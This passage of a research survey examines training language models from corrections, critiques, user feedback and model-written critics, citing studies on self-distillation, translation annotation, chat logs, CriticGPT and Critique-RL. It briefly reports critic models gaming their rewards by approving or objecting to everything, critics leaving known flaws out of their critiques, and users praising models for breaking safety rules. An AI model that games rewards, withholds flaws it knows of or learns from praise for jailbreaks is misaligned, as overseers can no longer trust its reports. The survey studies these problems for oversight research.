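Seeing the solution might help a teacher answer correctly without helping it find the student's mistake. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. On maths problems that Qwen3 8B had failed in 12 attempts, the model's new attempts were correct 0% of the time without the solution and 58.6% of the time with it. Giving the model the solution also raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5% when it continued from a point just after a student's error.

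But when asked whether the work so far was correct, models that had read the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial answers that contained an error. The 4B and 8B models flagged a smaller share with the solution than without it. A teacher can reach the right answer by following the solution, without identifying where the student went wrong. Missing the error matters because the training signal is useful only if it discourages the tokens that caused the failure.

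Giving the teacher the solution also contributes less to students' gains than the early results suggested. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher had thinking on as well as the solution, while the student had neither. Adhinarta and colleagues separated these two effects by giving the teacher the right solution, a solution to a different problem, or none. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3 8B with thinking off, averaged over three maths competitions. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

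| What the teacher saw | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| A solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. The students learned to write the long reasoning that the same model already produced with thinking on, and learning this didn't require a solution.

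Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that teachers without solutions trained better students than teachers with them, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. In tests by Adhinarta and colleagues, by contrast, removing the solution made the 4B student worse, though a solution to a different problem worked as well as the right one. In both audits, large gains were possible without the right solution.

Giving the teacher a solution can still help the student when the training method is more careful. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the teacher's preferences that come only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while standard OPSD lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Teacher and student both had thinking on, so without a solution they would have been identical and the student would have learned nothing. The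 small gain must therefore have come from the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal also tried training on written corrections. They gave the teacher the solution and an instruction for repairing a specific error, then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's successful repairs. The student became better at predicting repairs in new problems, but recovered from errors less often than after standard OPSD. The test had at most 25 new questions per model, and the models already solved about nine in ten of them before this training, so there was little room to improve.

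### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

The evidence so far suggests that a full solution is a poor guide because it doesn't follow the student model's own approach. Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this idea in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. A 32-billion-parameter critic read each maths answer from the student, Qwen3 1.7B, alongside the reference solution. It copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, staying as close as possible to the student's approach. Kara and Ersoy call this a step-aligned critique, though in this report's terms it is closer to an edit.

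One student was trained with a teacher given these critiques, another with a teacher given the reference solutions, and a third with GRPO. The table shows results (%) on 30 new problems, with 12 answers per problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-aligned critiques | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |
| Reference solutions | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
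| GRPO | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |

The token advantages help explain the difference. When the teacher had read a reference solution, nearly every token in the student's answer had a negative advantage, even when the answer was correct, because the solution used different wording and a different method. When the teacher had read a step-aligned critique instead, correct steps had positive advantages and the strongly negative advantages were at the error.

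Copying the correct steps was essential. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the correct tokens again had negative advantages. Kara and Ersoy suggest that models tend to repeat text in their prompt, so the teacher favours the student's correct wording only if the critique repeats it. If a student's whole approach was wrong, the critic had nothing to copy and wrote a full solution, which gave the same diffuse signal as a reference solution.

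This is promising evidence for critiques that follow the student's work, but the experiment was very small. The five-point gap in average accuracy corresponds to fewer than two of the 30 problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, which inflates the scores.

The 16-point lead over GRPO is even harder to interpret because the self-distillation runs used a teacher with thinking on and a student with thinking off. In the audits, this combination produced gains even without a solution. A teacher with no feedback would have been a useful control. The comparison between critiques and solutions is fairer because both used the same combination.

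Step-aligned critiques are also the most expensive of the three options, according to *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a plain-language account by Gensyn, the company where Kara and Ersoy work. A capable critic has to respond to every new answer, while a developer can reuse a reference solution throughout training.

### Writing a critique before scoring

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026), Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the weak signal from solutions. To find an error, a model has to compare the student's answer with the solution step by step. A teacher that only re-scores tokens never makes this comparison explicitly, so the researchers had the model write a critique first and gave that to the teacher in place of the solution. Each critique quoted the faulty sentences and explained what was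 wrong with them.

They tested the idea on wrong answers to logic puzzles and maths problems, in which language models had marked the errors. For each answer, they compared how much the teacher's probabilities changed just after the error with how much they changed after earlier, correct sentences. When the teacher was given a solution, the difference for Qwen3 1.7B was between −0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the task. When it was given critiques from GPT-5.2, the difference was between 0.75 and 0.99, and the teacher also gave the student's faulty continuation a lower probability.

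The teacher was also more likely to reconsider when given a critique than when given a solution. In the puzzles, its top choice was a word such as "wait" or "but" at 23.9% of the tokens examined after an error when it had a critique, compared with 4.9% when it had a solution. The quotation in the critique mainly helped the change occur in the right place, while the explanation mainly led the teacher to disfavor the faulty reasoning.

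GPT-5.2 both wrote the critiques and helped decide which errors counted, which may have made the critiques look more accurate than they were. But critiques also outperformed solutions on a set of answers in which people had marked the errors. When Qwen3 1.7B wrote its own critiques, the effects were in the same direction but much weaker. It quoted something close to a marked error in about 20% of answers, compared with around 60% for GPT-5.2.

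A stronger training signal did not make critiques clearly better than solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on larger puzzles. GRPO alone solved 50.9%. Adding a teacher that saw critiques from GPT-5 mini raised this by 5.5 points, and adding one that saw solutions raised it by 5.8. Using both raised accuracy to 60.6%, so critiques seem to add something that solutions don't. The combination still reached 59.3% when the student wrote the critiques itself, which took only 6% of training time.

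Keeping GRPO in the training may also have helped, because its reward could counteract a misleading teacher. The experiment is too small to settle whether critiques avoid the failures that the audits found on new problems, although its test puzzles were larger than those used in training. Every critic in it, including the student, had read the reference solution, as had Kara and Ersoy's critic. These experiments therefore show that a critique can be a better way to pass on what a solution contains, but not that a model can find its own mistakes without seeing a solution.

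## Studies of the people who write corrections and critiques

In most of the experiments described so far, a language model wrote the critiques or played the user. People who do this work need time and pay, disagree with one another and overlook mistakes, which affects what a model can learn from them. The most detailed measurements come from translation, where correcting a machine's draft is an established job.

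### Correcting and marking translations

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people to review machine translations of TED talks from English into German. All were native German speakers with advanced English, and eight were studying translation or interpreting. Each person corrected 100 sentences by rewriting the German, marked the wrong words in another 100 without correcting them, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

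Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. Every annotator corrected first and marked afterwards, so practice may explain part of the difference. When annotators could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences. They tended to save corrections for sentences with missing or misplaced words, which a marking can't show. Six of the ten still said they generally preferred correcting, although marking was faster and therefore paid more per hour.

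To compare agreement, Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to the share of words marked or changed. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between annotators, alpha was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. Individual annotators were also more consistent on repeated sentences when correcting (0.82) than when marking (0.52). These figures measure agreement on how much of a sentence was wrong, not on which words were wrong.

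In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), Berger, Riezler and colleagues measured how well three professional translators agreed when marking errors in machine-translated software documentation. On the 43 sentences that all three annotated, agreement (alpha) was 0.31 for the share of wrong words and 0.47 for which words were wrong. Professionals also disagree a good deal, then, but less about individual words than about the overall quality of a sentence.

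### Needless edits and surviving errors

Annotators in the 2020 study left 26% of the translations unmarked, but when correcting they left only 3 out of 1,035 (0.3%) unchanged. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of this gap is justified, because a translation with a missing word can need correction even if it contains nothing to mark. But Kreutzer and colleagues also found clear cases of over-editing. For "It was a thick forest", the machine translation was "Es war ein dicker Wald". The annotator rightly replaced "dicker", the wrong word for "thick" here, but also changed the correct "Es war" ("it was") to the wordier "Es handelte sich um". A model trained on this correction gets no signal about which change was necessary.

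The opposite problem is an error that survives into the correction, which Kreutzer and colleagues call the "telephone game" effect. One speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine translation attached "today" to "look" instead. The annotator then edited the sentence into fluent German, but it wrongly means "I study the chemistry of the oceans daily". In another sentence, the machine translation changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the annotator left the error in place.

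According to Kreutzer and colleagues, subtle errors often go uncorrected when the same sentence contains a more obvious one. Dasgupta and Luby's proof allows an expert to fix the obvious errors first, because the learner tries again and the expert can fix the subtler ones later. If a log has only one correction per sentence, there is no later chance to fix the remaining errors, and training treats them as part of a correct answer.

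Annotators also lacked information that the original translators had. The German word for "artist" in "I am a nomadic artist" depends on the speaker's gender. The annotators saw only the text and left the masculine form in the corrected version, although the speaker was a woman.

### What the translation model learned

Kreutzer and colleagues used the annotations to fine-tune the model that had produced the translations. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches an independent reference translation.

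| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |
| One-fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| All markings | 24.6 |
| Randomly chosen markings | 24.1 |
| Corrections reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.6 |
| Markings reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.5 |

The full sets of corrections and markings contained almost the same number of sentences and led to the same score. Markings gave the larger gain for equal effort, since all the markings took about as much work as one-fifth of the corrections, but this advantage appeared only after about five and a half hours of annotation. Three bilingual raters slightly preferred the model trained on corrections. They judged its translations better than the original model's in 49% of cases and worse in 35%, compared with 43% and 36% for the model trained on markings.

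The last two rows seem to show that a sentence-level judgement helped as much as a full correction, but two things make this doubtful. A model that picked up the annotators' style could lose points for good translations that differ from the reference. The weight is also hard to interpret because the published formula gives more weight to sentences with more errors, which would make sense for training on the corrected text but not on the model's own flawed output. If the corrected text was the target, the test never removed the content of the corrections.

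The model was a recurrent network that predates large language models, and no method improved it by as much as one BLEU point, so these training results are mostly of historical interest. Later models can also use markings without further training. Berger and colleagues asked Llama 13B to correct its own translations with and without the translators' markings. They checked 100 sentences in which the model had changed many of the marked words. The changes were right in 67% of sentences when the model had seen the markings and in 32% when it hadn't. The markings made little difference to GPT-3.5, which changed 77% of the faulty words without seeing them and 78% after seeing them.

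### Staying close to the draft

Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees *anchoring*. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, measured its effect on professional translators. The translators edited German drafts from two machine translation systems, one among the best available in 2023 and the other of middling quality. Expert raters then counted and weighted the errors, so a lower score is better.

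Professional editing improved the average score of the weaker system's drafts from 6.45 to 3.83, where lower is better. That was still worse than the stronger system's drafts, which scored 3.30 before editing and 2.98 after. When the same researchers tested translation from Chinese into English, the weaker system's edited drafts and the stronger system's unedited drafts were about equal.

Editors changed 68% of the passages from the stronger system. They fixed many minor errors and raised the share of error-free passages from 34% to 46%, but reduced the number of major errors by only 4%. Most major errors were errors of meaning, so this small reduction fits the telephone game effect.

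The editors changed only 35% of the passages that another professional had translated, although these contained more major errors than the stronger machine's drafts (263 against 211) and had a worse average score. Liu, Riley and colleagues suggest that editors notice errors more easily in a machine's less familiar phrasing than in text that sounds familiar. If so, editors may miss more errors as models come to write more like people.

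Starting from a draft is still often a good choice. Edited drafts from the stronger system were among the best translations in both language pairs. Editing also costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch, according to earlier studies and internal data cited by Liu, Riley and colleagues.

Anchoring can be even stronger when people approve or reject a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, with five people per quotation. When annotators worked without suggestions, a majority chose the same label as GPT-4 for 40% of the labels it assigned. This rose to between 81% and 87% when annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase.

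GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Annotators applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions. GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (where 1 is perfect) when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. So high agreement among reviewers who saw the same draft is weak evidence that they are right.

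Annotators who saw the suggestions were no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their work. The increase isn't all error, because the themes were open to interpretation and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the labels people would have chosen alone. The effect also seems to hold for experts. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 44% to 72% when they saw its suggestions.

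### Ratings, comments and better replies in one system

Few studies have collected several kinds of feedback from the same people in the same conversations. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) did so with two chatbots that could search the internet. Paid workers asked the bots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing a dog breed, and rated every reply as good or bad. For a bad reply, they wrote a comment on what was wrong and corrected the step they blamed by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant part of the search results, or writing a better reply.

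The table shows the percentage of replies that workers rated as good after each bot had trained on one or more kinds of feedback.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Ratings, used to pick the best of several replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Ratings, used to steer the choice of each word | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
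| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Corrections to the faulty step, and ratings | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Better replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than ratings did, but ratings helped SeeKeR more, so neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Corrections to the faulty step helped both bots more than better replies did, especially SeeKeR, which has a separate stage for each step, so the stages can each be trained directly. Combining corrections with ratings worked best. Scheurer and colleagues also got their best results by combining critiques with preferences.

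This was a weak test of the comments' value, because the bots learned from them by predicting what the worker would write and never used a comment to revise a reply. Xu, Ung and colleagues left open whether another method would make better use of the comments.

The first round of training data contained ratings of 38,523 replies but only 6,601 better replies, so the table compares what each kind of feedback yields from the same conversations. One better reply may have helped more than one rating, but this is hard to judge because training on better replies could also include the bot's own replies that workers had rated as good.

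Xu, Ung and colleagues warned that the behavior of paid workers does not reliably predict that of the public. Requests for detailed feedback might drive ordinary users away, and some users might deliberately teach a bot to say false or abusive things.

### What users write to chatbots

Ordinary users give a lot of feedback without being asked, while trying to get a better answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users retried with feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, users retried with feedback in 83% of messages.

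Praise is rare and unreliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared WildChat with LMSYS, a collection from a website where visitors test models against each other. The requests that led to praise were better written than average in WildChat but worse than average in LMSYS, where many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reward it for breaking those rules. Refusals explain few of the complaints, since under 3% of the models' replies were refusals.

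Even a sincere complaint may not apply to other users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The remark is useful for that user, but a model trained on it might give everyone vegan recipes. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the critical feedback in a sample of real conversations as feedback that should apply to every user with the same request. A person checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%.

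Preferences also vary between users. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. They also found that training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

### Training on users' messages

Attempts to train on this feedback have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o mini write new answers to the original requests in conversations where the user had later complained. In one version they gave it both the request and the complaint, and in the other only the request. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers with supervised fine-tuning.

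On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, models trained on answers informed by complaints scored higher in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they scored lower in all four. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

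Jin and colleagues got better results with a different method. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers after reading the user's next message, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. A control model trained on rewrites that it produced without seeing the user's message. Acting as the user, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. It preferred the untrained model's answers 32.5% of the time, the control's 46.3%, and the message-trained model's 52.0%, so the messages account for about 30% of the total gain. On two standard benchmarks, the two trained models scored within about one point of each other, except on one measure that doesn't adjust for answer length.

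Jin and colleagues also found that written feedback worked well only when combined with a numerical score. They used a separate reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, and further filters to remove poor prompts. With filtering, training raised scores by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message directly as the feedback in SDPO. In one example, the model answers a yes-or-no question with "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. Given the objection, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns little from messages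 that aren't feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. The model's scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five tests. With randomly selected conversations, the gains were smaller and the maths and coding score fell by 0.6 points. A smaller model, Qwen3 4B, improved by 8.2 points on a general test of helpfulness but fell by 1.2 points on maths and coding, even with the selected conversations. The researchers point out that the method can't distinguish sincere users from those trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

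Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underestimate users' feedback because language models judge the results. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model improve each answer, with or without feedback. A second model, which was given the right fix, checked whether the error was gone. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed, with some figures based on a smaller sample.

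| Feedback given to the reviser | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each extra piece of information helped, and the weaker model gained far more. For Qwen3 8B, about a third of the full gain came from being told only that a problem existed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had removed the error only with feedback, and had a stronger model compare the revisions made with and without feedback. The stronger model, which wasn't told about the error, preferred the correct revision only 55% of the time. With feedback from real conversations, it did so 34% of the time, but this figure is much less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator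 on those conversations. The 55% figure is good evidence that model judges can miss the improvements that feedback makes possible. The study didn't train any models, so it is unclear how much this bias affected the earlier training results.

### What conversation logs leave out

A log records what users complained about, which can differ greatly from what was wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a layout fault and another 10% have a factual error. Users notice and mention half of the layout faults but only a twentieth of the factual errors. For every 10,000 answers, the log will contain 500 complaints about layout and 50 about facts, so a model trained on it will mainly learn about layout.

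Silence from users is even harder to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have believed something false. Many people ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they would struggle to correct a wrong one. Others copy the text into a document and fix it there, where the chatbot's developer never sees the edit.

Users' behavior contains some of the missing information. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read models' answers, and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of a model that predicts people's preferences from 55% to 64%. Collecting such data from the public would raise privacy concerns.

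Public logs also contain reactions to older models. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new models on complaints about answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's but kept the users' original replies, so a user might appear to complain about a fault that the new answer doesn't have. A company that trains on its own model's recent conversations would avoid this problem, but its data would still include only what users choose to mention.

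### The value of an hour of annotation

A correction that takes as long as five ratings is worth the effort only if it teaches the model at least five times as much as one rating. The earlier example of filing complaints under 1,000 category codes shows when it does. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to mark a code as right or wrong and five minutes to supply the right one, and that when the model is wrong, each of the other 999 codes is equally likely to be right.

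If the model is right half the time, a rating provides 1 bit of information about the right code. A correction provides that bit and, half the time, another 10 bits that identify the right code among the remaining 999. Its average is therefore about 6 bits, and an hour yields 60 bits from ratings or 72 from corrections. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy. In the last column, the reviewer rates every answer but supplies a code only when the model's is wrong, which takes five minutes in all.

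| Model's accuracy | Bits per hour: rate everything | Bits per hour: five minutes on every answer | Bits per hour: correct only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 60 | 72 | 120 |
| 90% | 28 | 18 | 63 |

Corrections are far more useful than ratings when the model is nearly always wrong. When it is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who spends five minutes on every answer achieves less than one who only rates them. Correcting only the wrong answers is never worse than either approach, and it is much better when the model is fairly accurate.

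These figures measure information about the right answer, and a training method may use only part of it. They also hold only if reviewers make no mistakes and each request has one right answer. A correction reveals less when several answers are acceptable, and it is misleading when it retains an error from the draft. Writing an answer from scratch would avoid anchoring on the draft, but if editing costs 60% as much as writing, each new answer would cost about as much as eight ratings.

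Correcting only the wrong answers also depends on reviewers leaving good answers alone, which Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators almost never did when their task was to correct. A developer could ask for a verdict first and open the text for editing only if the verdict is "wrong". This would also record the verdict on the original answer, which Pour and colleagues showed can be valuable.

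## Tests of critiques written by models

People are too slow to criticise everything a model writes during training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced programmers paid by OpenAI to review model-written code took a median of about 50 minutes per review. At that pace, reviewing eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts would take more than 66,000 hours. Most of the training experiments used models as critics because they cost far less.

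Critic models also make a different pattern of mistakes from human reviewers. Human reviewers disagree with one another, so some of their errors cancel out. A critic model that misunderstands a Python library may repeat the same false claim in every critique of code that uses it. If the model in training misunderstands the library in the same way, the critic will miss its mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models share errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting unsafe actions by an AI agent. The errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people.

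Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a response with an error and one in which another model had fixed it. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't. The errors it couldn't fix may simply be harder for any model to detect, but the result is consistent with the worry that a critic will miss the same errors as the learner.

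### Why a named flaw is easier to check

Suppose a person has to judge a model's summary of a 200-page contract. Finding a mistake might take a day. If a critic points out that clause 14 allows 30 days but the summary says 60, the person can check this in a minute, even if they couldn't write a better summary themselves. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument using the example of code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding it.

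*AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, is about models whose work people can no longer judge unaided. If evaluators don't check carefully, training may reward answers that look good but contain flaws. A critic as capable as the model might point out those flaws. The post calls this kind of help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

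The argument covers only the flaws that the critic names. If a critique lists three flaws, a person can check all three but would have to read the contract to find out whether there is a fourth.

To check whether models leave known flaws out of their critiques, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well it could state the flaw. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear trend of the gap between the two abilities narrowing. Even large models may therefore have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

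### Early critics for summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics by supervised fine-tuning on critiques that people had written. With a critic's help, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Assisted readers also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with reinforcement learning. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the bugs had been inserted deliberately, raters knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used its scores to train the critic. Critics trained without the altered code did much worse in automated tests.

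CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Catching more bugs went along with inventing more, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than unaided reviewers did.

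The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed some reviewers.

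McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved reviews, so they couldn't say what balance between missed and invented bugs is best for training. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

### Missed and invented flaws in newer critics

The most detailed recent evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

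The AI reviewers still made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human did. Most occurred because the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of material in long papers, or overstated minor issues. The comparison may also favour the AI reviewers somewhat, because they could raise at most five points. Human reviews averaged nearly nine, which left more room for weak ones.

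Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

Combining critiques from several AI systems can catch errors that the best single system misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a developer combines several systems' findings.

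All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the critic has to know what the paper should contain. This would be the most worrying weakness in oversight, because a person who checks only the critic's list won't find the omission either.

### How advice changes human judgement

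A critic's mistakes do less harm if its users catch them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, assistance made people less likely to catch mistakes. One form showed them three possible answers with reasons, and another split the question into smaller ones, most of which the model had already answered. The table shows how often committees of three people were right.

| Questions | Possible answers: without help | Possible answers: with help | Smaller questions: without help | Smaller questions: with help |
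|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did better on the questions that the model got right, but they became much less useful as a check on the model. The researchers did not assign the conditions as a proper experiment, so other differences may have contributed. The assistance also consisted of proposed answers, which people may be more tempted to accept than critiques.

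Two smaller studies tested something closer to critiques. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. They seldom changed their own ratings in response to a wrong assessment. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four raters, this study is just an illustration, but it fits the earlier finding that GPT-4's suggested labels made annotators' labels more similar.

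### Rewarding critics for improvement

Critics can also be trained without human raters. The critic comments on an answer, a second model revises the answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this reward teaches critics to prompt some useful changes but not to judge whether the original answer was right.

Let $r_1$ be 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $r_2$ be the same for the revision. Xi and colleagues tried rewarding the critic with $r_2$ and with the improvement $r_2-r_1$. The critic can't affect $r_1$, so both rewards favour the same critiques. They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

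An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 60% of first answers are correct. When the critic objects to an answer, the second model makes a correct answer wrong 40% of the time and corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time. When the critic approves, the answer stays the same. The table gives the average reward for three critics.

| Critic | Reward $r_2$ | Reward favouring repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.60 | 0.12 |
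| Objects to every answer | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The third critic does best under both rewards, but it has to be able to recognise wrong answers. A critic that can't do this yet earns more by approving everything under the first reward and by objecting to everything under the second. Xi and colleagues saw both tendencies in training. With $r_2$ or $r_2-r_1$, critics came to object too rarely to get many errors fixed, and with the third reward they came to object too often and spoiled correct answers. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

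The remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward only for saying correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, it receives $r_2$ plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table shows results (%) on MATH problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The critic and the answering model are built from the same base model.

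| Critic | 3B: final answers correct | 3B: verdicts correct | 7B: final answers correct | 7B: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| Rewarded only through revisions | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Two-stage training | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The reward for verdicts seems to matter more than the order of the stages. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second lowered the 3B model's final accuracy by only one point, to 47.6%. A poor critic could make a model less accurate than it was with no critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the critic that had only been fine-tuned reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%.

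The critic and the answering model were the same size, so a stronger critic can't explain these gains, though it might explain those in Song and colleagues' experiment. But training the critic required an answer key, and the answering model never trained on the critiques, so the results show an improvement in its revisions but not in its first answers.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts also has a weakness, because the critic can guess. This matters most for *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two responses and then name the better one, since a guess is right half the time.

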